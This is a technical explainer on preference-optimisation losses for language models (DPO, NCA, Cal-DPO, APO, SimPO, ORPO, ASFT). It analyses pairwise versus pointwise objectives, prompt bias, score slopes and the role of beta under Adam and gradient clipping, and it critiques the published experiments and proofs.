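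All of this assumes a beta of 0.1, but the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were far smaller. If the two log-ratios fall together with hardly any margin between them, then at the tuned beta of 0.0003, NCA's weight ratio reaches 1.25 only after a fall of about 390, and Cal-DPO's after about 185. For a 300-token response, a fall of 390 makes the average token almost four times less likely. APO-Zero's weight ratio, at its tuned beta of 0.003, can't reach 1.25 unless the margin exceeds 74.

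At these settings, the pointwise losses and DPO's loss are all nearly linear over the range of scores that a model passes through early in training. They therefore start out close to the linear losses, the one family that is both pairwise and pointwise. Any difference between them must come from later in training, when log-ratios may reach the hundreds, or from pairs of unusually long responses.

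### Prompt bias and model capacity

Gorbatovski and colleagues define a prompt's bias as the average score the model gives to the dataset's responses to that prompt. This average is higher for some prompts than for others, but it doesn't show which response to a prompt is better. They show that the average nearly always depends on the model's logits, so training can change it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that pointwise training uses capacity to remove prompt bias that the model could have used for harder pairs. Once a model has learned part of the ranking, further training can raise the chosen score relative to the rejected one in pairs that it still ranks wrongly, or it can remove prompt bias by shifting all the scores for a prompt. The shift doesn't directly improve a pairwise loss, but it does improve a pointwise loss, which keeps pushing chosen scores up and rejected scores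 down even in pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

They expect pointwise losses to do worse than pairwise ones only at intermediate difficulty. If the task is very hard for the model, it lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. If the task is easy, the model can remove the bias and still learn the ranking. In between, it has enough capacity to remove the bias, but not enough to learn the ranking as well. This matches their benchmarks, where pairwise losses were clearly ahead on UltraFeedback with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but not with a 3-billion-parameter model or on the easier TL;DR task.

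A toy version of preference learning tests this idea. Each run generates 2,000 examples. A prompt is a random number between 0 and 1, and its two responses are random quality scores centred at zero. In the biased condition, both scores gain 0.9 whenever the prompt is below 0.5. The response with the higher score is almost always chosen.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a small neural network with two pairwise losses (DPO and IPO) and four pointwise ones. The network takes the prompt and one response's score as input and outputs its own score. It has one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units. They kept beta at 1 and averaged each result over 1,000 random seeds. They measured how often the network ranked test pairs correctly and how much prompt bias remained in its scores.

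Their measure of prompt bias is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between prompts with the total variance. Let $V$ be the variance of the prompts' average scores, and $g^2$ the average squared distance of a score from its own prompt's average. With two responses per prompt,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{2V}{V+g^2}-1=\frac{V-g^2}{V+g^2}$$

If one prompt's responses score 3 and 1 and another's score −1 and −3, then $V$ is 4, $g^2$ is 1, and the correlation is 0.6. If each prompt's responses score 1 and −1, both prompts have the same average score and the correlation is −1, its lowest possible value.

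Without the added bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size, and the correlation approached −1 as the networks grew. With the bias, the correlation levelled off for the pairwise losses but fell further for the pointwise ones. The accuracies of the two groups overlapped considerably with one hidden unit. The pairwise losses were visibly more accurate with three units, but the gap disappeared above four.

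Gorbatovski and colleagues then computed the same correlation for the best real model from each method. On Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, where pairwise losses had the advantage, the pairwise losses also had higher correlations, as the hypothesis predicts. The results were mixed on the two 3-billion-parameter setups.

### How well the capacity explanation holds up

The toy experiment is good evidence that prompt bias can cause a gap between the two kinds of loss, because the gap appeared only when the bias was present. The network sizes at which it appeared also make sense. To satisfy a pointwise loss, the network has to subtract 0.9 from the scores for half the prompts. Three hidden units are enough for that, two to make a step at 0.5 and one to pass the response's score through. The gap was visible when the network had only those three units, and it disappeared when the network had a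 few more.

The hypothesis fits the smallest network less well, because that network has enough capacity to rank the pairs. Ranking only requires an output that rises with the response's score, and one hidden unit can produce that. If the network ranks pairs wrongly, the more likely reasons are that training got stuck or that the loss led it to use its one unit for something else. This differs from the case of a 3-billion-parameter model for which UltraFeedback is difficult, although the hypothesis treats the two as the same.

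The toy also differs from real training because its inputs contain prompt bias from the start. In a real run with log-ratios, the trained model begins as a copy of the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and there is no prompt bias to unlearn. The bias can only build up during training, for instance when some prompts' responses lose more probability than others'. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) is the exception among the four pointwise losses. It puts log-odds into separate logistic terms, so it starts with whatever bias the model's own probabilities contain. ASFT scored lowest of the four on the 8-billion-parameter model, which fits the hypothesis, though using log-odds could also have lowered its results for other reasons.

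Another difficulty is that the invariance applies to scores, while training changes parameters. In the earlier example with equal weights, one DPO step changed the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −4, so the pair's average fell by 2.5, even though that fall did not itself improve the DPO objective. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes a hypothetical shift of the scores, and that pairwise training can change prompt bias as a side effect. If prompt bias changes a lot, the pairwise model is also using its parameters to represent shifts, but the objective does not control them.

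The correlations from real models are weaker evidence than they look. The formula shows that a method can lower the correlation by shrinking the differences between prompts or by widening the gaps within them. If the two prompts in the first example above kept their averages of 2 and −2 but had gaps three times as wide, the correlation would fall from 0.6 to −0.38 even though no bias had been removed. The methods also differ in beta and in the kind of score, so their correlations do not measure the same quantity. Even a result without these problems would confirm only that pointwise losses reduce prompt bias, which the algebra already suggests. It would not show that reducing this bias lowers ranking quality.

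It is also hard to decide in advance which tasks are intermediate. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the two kinds of loss opened as the models grew, and on mathematics it was clear for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but not for the 7-billion one. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close again for a large enough model on the same data, but these experiments do not reach that point. The only easy case is TL;DR, where seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries more than 90% of the time. With win rates that high, differences between methods are hard to detect, whatever their cause.

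A simpler explanation doesn't involve capacity. In the table of shifted weights, the pair has the same margin in every column, but the separate logistic terms give its chosen response more than twice as much weight when both scores fall. A pair that the model already ranks correctly can therefore take up a large share of each update, leaving less for pairs that it still gets wrong. This would slow learning in a model of any size. Training for longer could distinguish the two explanations, because it should help if the problem is a shortage of updates but not if it is a shortage of capacity. Another test would be to subtract each prompt's average score inside a pointwise loss and see whether the gap disappears.

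The capacity hypothesis seems plausible but not well established. The invariance is a theorem and the toy result is clear, but extending that result from a network with three hidden units to one with eight billion parameters relies mostly on the similarity between two patterns of results.

### The case for fixing the level

A loss that determines each response's score separately is often called anchored. In the derivation of DPO, the log-ratio of a response under the optimal policy is its reward divided by beta, minus $\log Z(x)$. This last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin, and DPO can learn the margin without knowing it. The level of each log-ratio still depends on the term, so an anchored loss needs an estimate or an assumed value for it.

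In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) present NCA, which takes a single response and predicts whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference policy, whereas DPO takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. NCA's prediction depends on how much more likely the response is under one policy than under the other, so its loss fixes the absolute value of the log-ratio. DPO's optimal scores are determined only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

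With only two responses per prompt, the estimate is crude because it treats them as the only responses the reference policy could produce, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The best policy would then double the probability of the good one, which is why NCA's chosen weight reaches zero at a score of $\log 2$.

The theory is also exact only when beta is 1. Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely responses and the optimal policy gives them 75% and 25%. NCA's optimal scores are then $\log 1.5$ and $\log 0.5$. With beta at 0.5, the log-ratios must be twice as large to produce those scores, which would require probabilities of 112.5% and 12.5%. No model can reach this target, so at small values of beta the anchor only indicates the direction in which the probabilities should move.

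Chen, He and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. For Mixtral 8×7B, the larger of their two models, the average score on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks was 56.3 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowered it to 50.1, and NCA raised it to 57.9.

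The difference was larger for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which scored 35.7 with NCA and 25.5 with DPO, but it is harder to interpret. Nearly all of it comes from three sets of school-level arithmetic problems. Unlike the larger model, the Mistral model had not first been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions. A loss that raises the likelihood of those solutions partly makes up for the missing fine-tuning, which could explain much of the gain.

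Chen, He and colleagues suggest NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and the chosen one is often the right answer, but think DPO may suit general instruction-following better. Their own results mildly support this. They extended DPO to prompts with several rated responses, and the resulting loss, InfoNCA, is still unchanged by a joint shift. On UltraFeedback with four responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored slightly higher than NCA on two tests of general chat, though NCA did slightly better in direct comparisons with DPO.

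In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead effectively set $\log Z(x)$ to zero by defining a log-ratio as calibrated if it equals the true reward divided by $\beta$. Preference pairs don't come with true rewards, so they assign +1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one, which gives the targets of $\pm1/(2\beta)$. A pair of excellent answers therefore gets the same targets as a pair of poor ones.

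In the Cal-DPO paper's training curves on UltraFeedback and TL;DR, the log-ratio of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 28.1%, the DPO version 21.8% and the Cal-DPO version 34.9%. However, CPO, which sets no target for either response's score, solved 33.1%, so most of the gain over DPO on this benchmark may not require such a target.

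Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained on the mathematical part of UltraInteract, tuning each loss separately, and found that pairwise losses matched or beat the pointwise ones, including NCA and Cal-DPO. This weakens the claim that mathematics in itself calls for an anchored loss. DPO may have done poorly in the earlier comparisons partly because of its hyperparameters, especially since Chen, He and colleagues report that it can collapse under some settings while NCA is more tolerant. That tolerance is useful when developers can't run a large hyperparameter search.

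The argument for APO is different because it doesn't assume that the chosen response should become more likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference pair only ranks two answers. If a model usually writes answers that score 9 out of 10, and a pair contains answers that score 8 and 6, raising the probability of the better one may make the model worse. They estimate that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

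They therefore offer two losses. APO-Zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and is meant for data that are better than the model's own output. APO-Down is for a model that is already better than the data. It pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one further down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Down}}=\sigma(\beta h_w)-\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)$$

The second term is pairwise, and the first sets the direction in which the chosen response moves. At the start of training, the two terms cancel for the chosen response, so its weight is zero and the update affects only the rejected one. Once a margin develops while the chosen log-ratio is still near zero, the chosen weight becomes negative. Unlike DPO, APO lets developers choose the direction based on data quality, though entanglement can still interfere.

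D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared both versions of APO with DPO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and an APO loss did best on each. The strongest combination improved Llama 3 8B by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose scores correlate closely with human judgements of models. It used pairs made up of the model's own answer and a minimal revision of it by GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to those pairs rather than to the loss.

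## The score inside the loss: reference ratios, odds, length and beta

The comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses took the score as given, in most examples DPO's log-ratio. Other losses use a different score in the same formulas. This changes how steeply the score rises with the response's log-probability, which is one of the two slopes that determine each gradient weight. It also changes where a pair falls on the loss curve.

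### Five scores and their slopes

Let $a$ be a response's log-probability and $n$ its number of tokens. Then $p=e^{a/n}$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, or average token probability for short. SimPO's score is $\log p$, the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds of $p$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two scores from other variants. AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's score with a parameter $\alpha$. The f-DPO family replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with other divergences. Its forward-KL version averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained model's, which changes the score from the log-ratio $h$ to minus the inverse of the probability ratio.

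The table leaves out beta, which multiplies every score and slope. The last two columns use the pair from the earlier example, whose responses have log-probabilities of −115 and −105, log-ratios of +5 and −5, and 100 tokens each. For AlphaPO, $\alpha$ is 2, the best setting Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the pairwise objective on mathematics.

| Score | Formula | Slope in $a$ | Slopes, chosen and rejected | Weight ratio in a pairwise loss |
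|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (DPO) | $h=a-a_{\text{ref}}$ | $1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Length-normalised (SimPO) | $\log p$ | $\tfrac1n$ | 0.010, 0.010 | 1 |
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | $\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}$ | $\tfrac{1}{n(1-p)}$ | 0.0146, 0.0154 | 0.95 |
| AlphaPO | $\tfrac1\alpha\big(1-p^{-\alpha}\big)$ | $\tfrac{1}{n}\,p^{-\alpha}$ | 0.100, 0.082 | 1.22 |
| Forward KL (f-DPO) | $-e^{-h}$ | $e^{-h}$ | 0.0067, 148 | 0.00005 |

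A pairwise loss weights the two scores equally, so the ratio of its weights on the two log-likelihood gradients depends only on the slopes of the scores. These weights stay equal throughout training only if the score is linear in the log-probability, with the same slope for both responses. DPO's log-ratio meets this condition. SimPO's score is also linear, but its slope is $1/n$ for a response of length $n$, so the weights are equal only when both responses have the same length. The other three scores are nonlinear, so their weight ratios change with the probabilities.

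AlphaPO's score approaches SimPO's as $\alpha$ goes to zero. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to the less likely response, and a negative $\alpha$ gives more weight to the more likely one. At $\alpha=-1$ the score's slope is $p/n$, which is the weight SimPER uses.

The forward-KL score has the most lopsided weights. In a pairwise loss, the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin between the log-ratios. At a margin of 10, the rejected response's weight is about 22,000 times as large as the chosen one's. This imbalance may be why the score trailed DPO on mathematics, which Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected from earlier results.

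### How the log-odds factor grows

The log-odds slope is $1/(1-p)$ times SimPO's. This factor is small for ordinary prose, where average token probabilities are often well below one half, but it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

| Chosen $p$ | Factor $1/(1-p)$ | Weight ratio if the rejected $p$ is 0.04 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.08 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.4 |
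| 0.95 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 |

ORPO's preference term gives more weight to whichever response is more likely, but the imbalance is serious only for predictable text, such as code or a routine calculation. When the rejected response is more likely, the term puts more weight on lowering its probability than on raising that of the chosen response.

All of this depends on length normalisation. In the worked pair, a whole 100-token response has a probability of around $10^{-50}$. Without the division by length, $1-p$ would be practically 1, and the log-odds would be practically equal to the plain log-probability.

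Because of the curvature, the earlier result that a pairwise loss ignores joint shifts applies to shifts in the scores, not necessarily to shifts in the log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have average token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and both double to 0.8 and 0.6. SimPO's margin stays the same because the ratio is still 4 to 3. The log-odds margin rises from 0.44 to 0.98, so ORPO's loss falls even though the model favours the chosen response by the same factor as before.

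### Why SimPO divides by length

A summed log-probability is a poor score on its own because it falls as the response gets longer. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, and the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200. The margin is then +100 before any training, and a logistic loss gives the pair almost no weight. If the lengths are swapped, the margin starts at −100 and the pair gets the maximum weight. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

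The ablations by Meng and colleagues fit this account. When they removed the division by length, the trained model had a negative per-token margin on pairs whose chosen response was shorter. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability rose from 0.34 to 0.82. The model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned one. Part of the drop may come from scale. Summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them makes the score hundreds of times larger, so a beta that suits SimPO would push nearly every pair to one end of the logistic curve.

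DPO doesn't divide by length, but subtracting the reference policy's log-probability partly corrects for it. A long response has a low log-probability under both models, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of length, and every log-ratio starts at zero. Length still affects how fast a log-ratio can move, because a change of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over 100 tokens and 20 over 200. Meng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.59 for DPO, which falls between the values for the other two. DPO's answers were still no longer than SimPO's, so the correlation doesn't directly measure how much a model writes.

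Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be read as using a uniform reference policy, which gives every token the same probability. This reading works only because SimPO divides the log-probability by the response's length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a uniform reference adds about 11.8 per token to the log-ratio. Averaging over tokens makes this constant the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin. If the log-ratios were summed instead, the margin would include an extra 11.8 for each token of difference in length.

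### The target margin

SimPO also subtracts a constant $\gamma$ inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\log p_w-\log p_l)-\gamma\big)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to adding $\gamma$ to the rejected response's score. The chosen weight is $\tfrac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(\log p_w-\log p_l)\big)$, and the rejected weight is the same with $n_l$ in place of $n_w$. Changing $\gamma$ doesn't affect the ratio of the two weights, only the score difference at which they fade. With $\gamma=0$, each weight drops to half its maximum when the two responses have the same average token probability. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it reaches half only when the chosen response's average token probability is 1.65 times the rejected one's. A pair whose score difference exceeds $\gamma$ gets less and less weight as the difference grows, but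 the loss doesn't pull it back, as IPO's does when a pair overshoots its target.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on the first Mistral model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on the instruction-tuned one. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs the model ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. The likelihood of chosen responses dropped as $\gamma$ grew.

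The best value of $\gamma/\beta$, the target in units of log-probability per token, varies a lot between runs. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for it on mathematics, the best value was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.05 for the 14-billion one. They tried values below 0.1 only for the larger model, so the true gap may be smaller.

### An identity that links ORPO and ASFT

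ORPO and ASFT each add a preference term, with strength $\lambda$, to a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. ORPO's preference term compares the two log-odds, and ASFT's gives each its own logistic term. The two are closer than they look. The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so $\sigma(s)=p$ and $\sigma(-s)=1-p$ when $s=\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}$. ASFT's preference term is therefore

$$-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

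For ORPO, $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ is the chosen odds divided by the sum of the two odds. Multiplying top and bottom by $(1-p_w)(1-p_l)$ gives

$$\sigma(s_w-s_l)=\frac{p_w(1-p_l)}{D},\qquad D=p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)$$

Taking minus the logarithm, ORPO's preference term equals ASFT's plus $\log D$.

If two independent coins land heads with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$, ASFT maximises the probability that the chosen coin lands heads and the rejected coin lands tails. $D$ is the probability that exactly one coin lands heads, so ORPO maximises the probability of the same outcome given that exactly one does. DPO is related in the same way to separate logistic terms on log-ratios, with $\sigma(\beta h)$ as the probability of heads. The relation holds for pairwise logistic losses and their pointwise counterparts in general, and has little to do with odds.

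Since $D$ is a probability, $\log D$ is never positive, so ORPO's loss never exceeds ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state the extra condition that $p_w+p_l$ is at most 1. The bound holds without it, and two average token probabilities can easily add up to more than 1.

They then infer that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. That doesn't follow. Lowering an upper bound limits how high the other quantity can be, but the other quantity may still rise underneath it:

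| | $p_w$ | $p_l$ | ASFT preference term | ORPO preference term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.37 |

Here ASFT's loss improves because the chosen response became much more likely, and ORPO's worsens because the rejected response gained even more in relative terms. The inference would be safe if training could bring ASFT's loss to zero, since ORPO's would then be zero too. But every token of the chosen response would have to be nearly certain, which isn't possible for ordinary text. ORPO's preference term is $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the model is indifferent between the two responses, so an upper bound above 0.69 doesn't show that the model prefers the chosen one. ASFT's loss falls below 0.69 only if $p_w(1-p_l)$ exceeds one half.

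Both preference terms already contain the fine-tuning loss $-\log p_w$, but this makes a separate fine-tuning term redundant only for ASFT. ASFT's chosen weight is always $1/n_w$, the same as in fine-tuning on the average log-probability, and its rejected weight is $p_l/\big(n_l(1-p_l)\big)$, which has the form of unlikelihood training. In ORPO, $\log D$ cancels most of the $-\log p_w$ once the rejected response is much less likely than the chosen one, so the preference term on its own then does little to train the model to imitate the chosen response. ORPO's chosen weight is $p_l/(n_wD)$. With $p_w$ at 0.35, that is 77% of the fine-tuning weight when $p_l$ is also 0.35, and 3% when $p_l$ has dropped to 0.01.

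### Moving fine-tuning into its own stage

In their original form, ORPO and ASFT train a base model in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning followed by training with the preference term alone. They used Llama 3.1 8B and took all the data from UltraFeedback. The fine-tuning stage used its chosen responses, so it added no new text. They allowed the one-stage runs up to two epochs to keep the training budgets similar. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

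| Starting model | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fine-tuning and preference terms | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning and preference terms | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Preference term only | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO reached 23.4% from the same fine-tuned model, so two-stage ORPO caught up with it. ASFT gained much less. Its 1.9-point improvement is just under two standard errors, though its Arena-Hard score also rose, from 7.5% to 10.6%.

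In the middle row, the separate stage did not help while the fine-tuning term stayed in the loss. This may be because that term can make the rejected response more likely along with the chosen one. With $\lambda$ at 1, equal lengths and both average token probabilities at 0.35, ORPO's preference term gives each response a gradient weight of $0.77/n$. The fine-tuning term adds $1/n$ to the chosen side, which raises the weight ratio to 2.3, and the ratio keeps growing as the preference term shrinks. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, any ratio above 1.8 made the rejected response more likely too.

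This may explain some of ORPO's weak results elsewhere. Meng and colleagues also started ORPO from a fine-tuned model, because that worked better than starting from the base model, but they kept the fine-tuning term in the objective. On their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, ORPO had a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

The first stage doesn't need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then trained each resulting model with each of eight preference losses. With 5–10% of the conversations, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 3%, but not with more data. Perhaps its chosen term, the closest of the three to plain fine-tuning, made up for some of the missing first-stage training.

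### What beta added to the odds losses

Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds by $\beta$, so $\beta=1$ recovers the original preference terms. They used $\beta=1$ with its best learning rate as the baseline and measured what tuning beta added. Their printed gradient for ASFT has the wrong sign on the rejected term, which as written would make the rejected response more likely.

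| Setup | Gain for ORPO | Gain for ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 3.46 points | 8.27 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 7.0 points | 43.4 points |

ASFT's final win rate on TL;DR was 87.2%, so its win rate without tuning must have been about 44%, not far above the 35.6% of the fine-tuned model it started from.

ASFT probably gained more than ORPO because beta changes its weight ratio. When both responses have the same length and an average token probability of 0.35, ASFT's ratio is 1.86 at $\beta=1$ but 1.06 at $\beta=0.1$, the best beta for the 8-billion-parameter model. ORPO's ratio is 1 at both settings, and beta only changes how soon its gradient shrinks. Lowering beta thus turns ASFT from fine-tuning with a penalty into something close to a pairwise loss.

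On TL;DR, the best beta for ASFT was 0.001, which makes the loss practically linear throughout training. Log-odds between −5 and +5 cover average token probabilities from 0.7% to 99.3%, and multiplying them by 0.001 keeps the logistic function within about 0.1 percentage points of one half. The gradient weight therefore barely shrinks as the model learns, a property that Rafailov and colleagues blamed for degenerate text. Here, a low learning rate and a single epoch apparently limited this problem.

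### The two jobs of beta

If beta is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, a smaller beta should let the model move further away. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can fail in training, because beta appears twice in DPO's weight:

$$d_w=d_l=\beta\cdot\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The first beta multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent it acts like a learning rate. The second sets how large the margin $m$ must be before the gradient weight becomes small. The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value when $\beta m$ reaches 2.94, which happens at a margin of 29 if beta is 0.1 and at 980 if beta is 0.003.

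Kruzhilov trained adapters on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. As beta increased, the model's final distance from the reference policy rose and then fell. The model hardly moved at betas much smaller than 0.002, but it ended with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

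A simple stopping rule reproduces this shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the weight drops below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$m^*=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac\beta\tau-1\Big)$$

The starting weight is $\beta/2$, so if beta is at most $2\tau$, the weight is already below the tolerance and the margin doesn't grow. The final margin is largest when beta is about $4.6\,\tau$ and declines at higher values. Kruzhilov estimates $\tau$ at about 0.0006 for these runs, so the margin should stay at zero for betas up to about 0.0012 and peak near 0.0028. The formula then gives a margin of about 465 at the peak, 275 at a beta of 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. He fitted $\tau$ to the same sweep, so the formula's agreement with the results supports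 the shape of the curve more than the specific values. A higher learning rate would lower $\tau$ and so let the margin grow at smaller betas.

DPO's loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product, so loss curves are misleading when beta changes. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run with a beta of 0.01 to one with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 points.

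To fix this, he divides the loss by beta and subtracts a constant so that it starts at zero. The weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for every beta, and the best policy for any positive beta stays the same. Under plain gradient descent, the new loss with learning rate $\beta\eta$ takes the same steps as DPO with learning rate $\eta$, and the results from the trained models were consistent with this. He therefore claims that the change makes tuning clearer, but not that it produces better models.

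Even the second role depends on more than the reference policy. Kruzhilov points out that if human judgements are noisy, the beta in the loss equals the penalty strength divided by the scale of the noise. Preference data alone can't separate the two, so a low beta may mean either a weak penalty or unreliable labels.

### What Adam and clipping change

Most developers train with Adam, which cancels beta's first job just as it cancels any other factor that multiplies the loss. The only obstacle is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that Adam adds to its divisor, the recent gradient size, to avoid dividing by zero. If $\bar g$ is the typical gradient of one parameter before multiplication by beta, the step is proportional to

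$$\frac{\beta\bar g}{\beta\bar g+10^{-8}}$$

This is close to 1 unless beta is tiny. In Kruzhilov's two AdamW runs, the beta at which the step is half its normal size started at about $7\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, and it fell as the gradients grew. A DPO beta of 0.003 is far above both, so with Adam and ordinary settings, beta mainly controls fading.

Adam also weakens the fading. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam's running average shrinks with them and restores the step size, which takes around 20 steps with the settings of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Only the difference in weight between the pairs in a batch remains.

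Gradient clipping scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit. If it acts on every step, all the gradients that reach the optimiser have the same length, so beta's first effect, scaling the gradient, disappears even without Adam. If it never acts, Adam cancels that scaling as before. If it acts on only some steps, a larger beta makes it act on more of them. This reduces the influence of the batches with the largest gradients, and Adam can't undo that.

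Kruzhilov warns that clipping can also make Adam's small constant matter more. This seems unlikely, because the constant matters only when gradients are tiny. In his UltraFeedback run with a beta of $10^{-6}$, the first gradient had a length of about 0.00009. If that length grew in proportion to beta, it would reach a clipping limit of 2 at a beta of about 0.02, so clipping would occur at ordinary betas.

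### Comparing betas across scores

The best beta differs greatly between losses, but much of the difference comes from the units of their scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best beta to be 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for ORPO. Multiplying each beta by the slope of its score gives the change in the scaled score per unit of the response's log-probability. For a 300-token response with an average token probability of 0.35, this change is 0.003 for DPO, 0.0033 for SimPO and 0.0026 for ORPO. The search grids were coarse, so the close agreement is partly luck.

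SimPO helps test what beta means because it has no reference policy, so its beta can't be the strength of a penalty for leaving one. Meng and colleagues still found that raising beta kept the model closer to its starting point under both SimPO and DPO, though the effect was stronger for DPO at high values. We would expect this if a larger beta makes the gradient weight fade at a smaller margin. A smaller beta gave better win rates in that setup, but in some others a beta as large as 10 did better.

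A higher learning rate and a lower beta both let the model move further from its starting point. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rates against the learning rate divided by beta, each loss's curve was similar at 3 and 8 billion parameters. Losses that use the reference policy were generally less likely to lose quality at poorly chosen settings than those that don't, but their best results were no better.

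## How published taxonomies sort the losses

Five publications classify these losses, and all of them find less variety than the number of names suggests. But two losses can be "the same" in at least three senses, and the publications differ in which they use.

Two losses are equivalent in the strictest sense if their formulas become equal after we rename constants or multiply a whole loss by a number. For example, Raheja and Pochhi write IPO as $(\beta m-1)^2$, which equals $\beta^2(m-1/\beta)^2$. This is the original IPO loss with $\beta/2$ in place of $\beta$, multiplied by a factor of $\beta^2$ that Adam mostly cancels.

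In a looser sense, two losses are the same if they are settings of one template. DPO and IPO both apply a function to the log-ratio margin, but they use different functions and so produce different updates. In the third sense, two losses are the same if the models trained with them get similar results, which equal formulas guarantee but a shared template doesn't.

### What each scheme takes as an axis

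*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (RPO; Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward model's estimate of how much better one response is than another. Training aims to bring the gap implied by the policy, $\beta m$, close to this target gap. The paper sorts losses mainly by how they measure the distance between the two gaps. One option is half the squared difference. The other converts both gaps into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them.

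With an infinite target gap, the KL distance becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which is the DPO loss. With a target gap of ½, the squared distance equals the IPO loss times $\beta^2/2$. RPO also varies the number of responses per prompt and whether they come from a fixed dataset or from the model during training.

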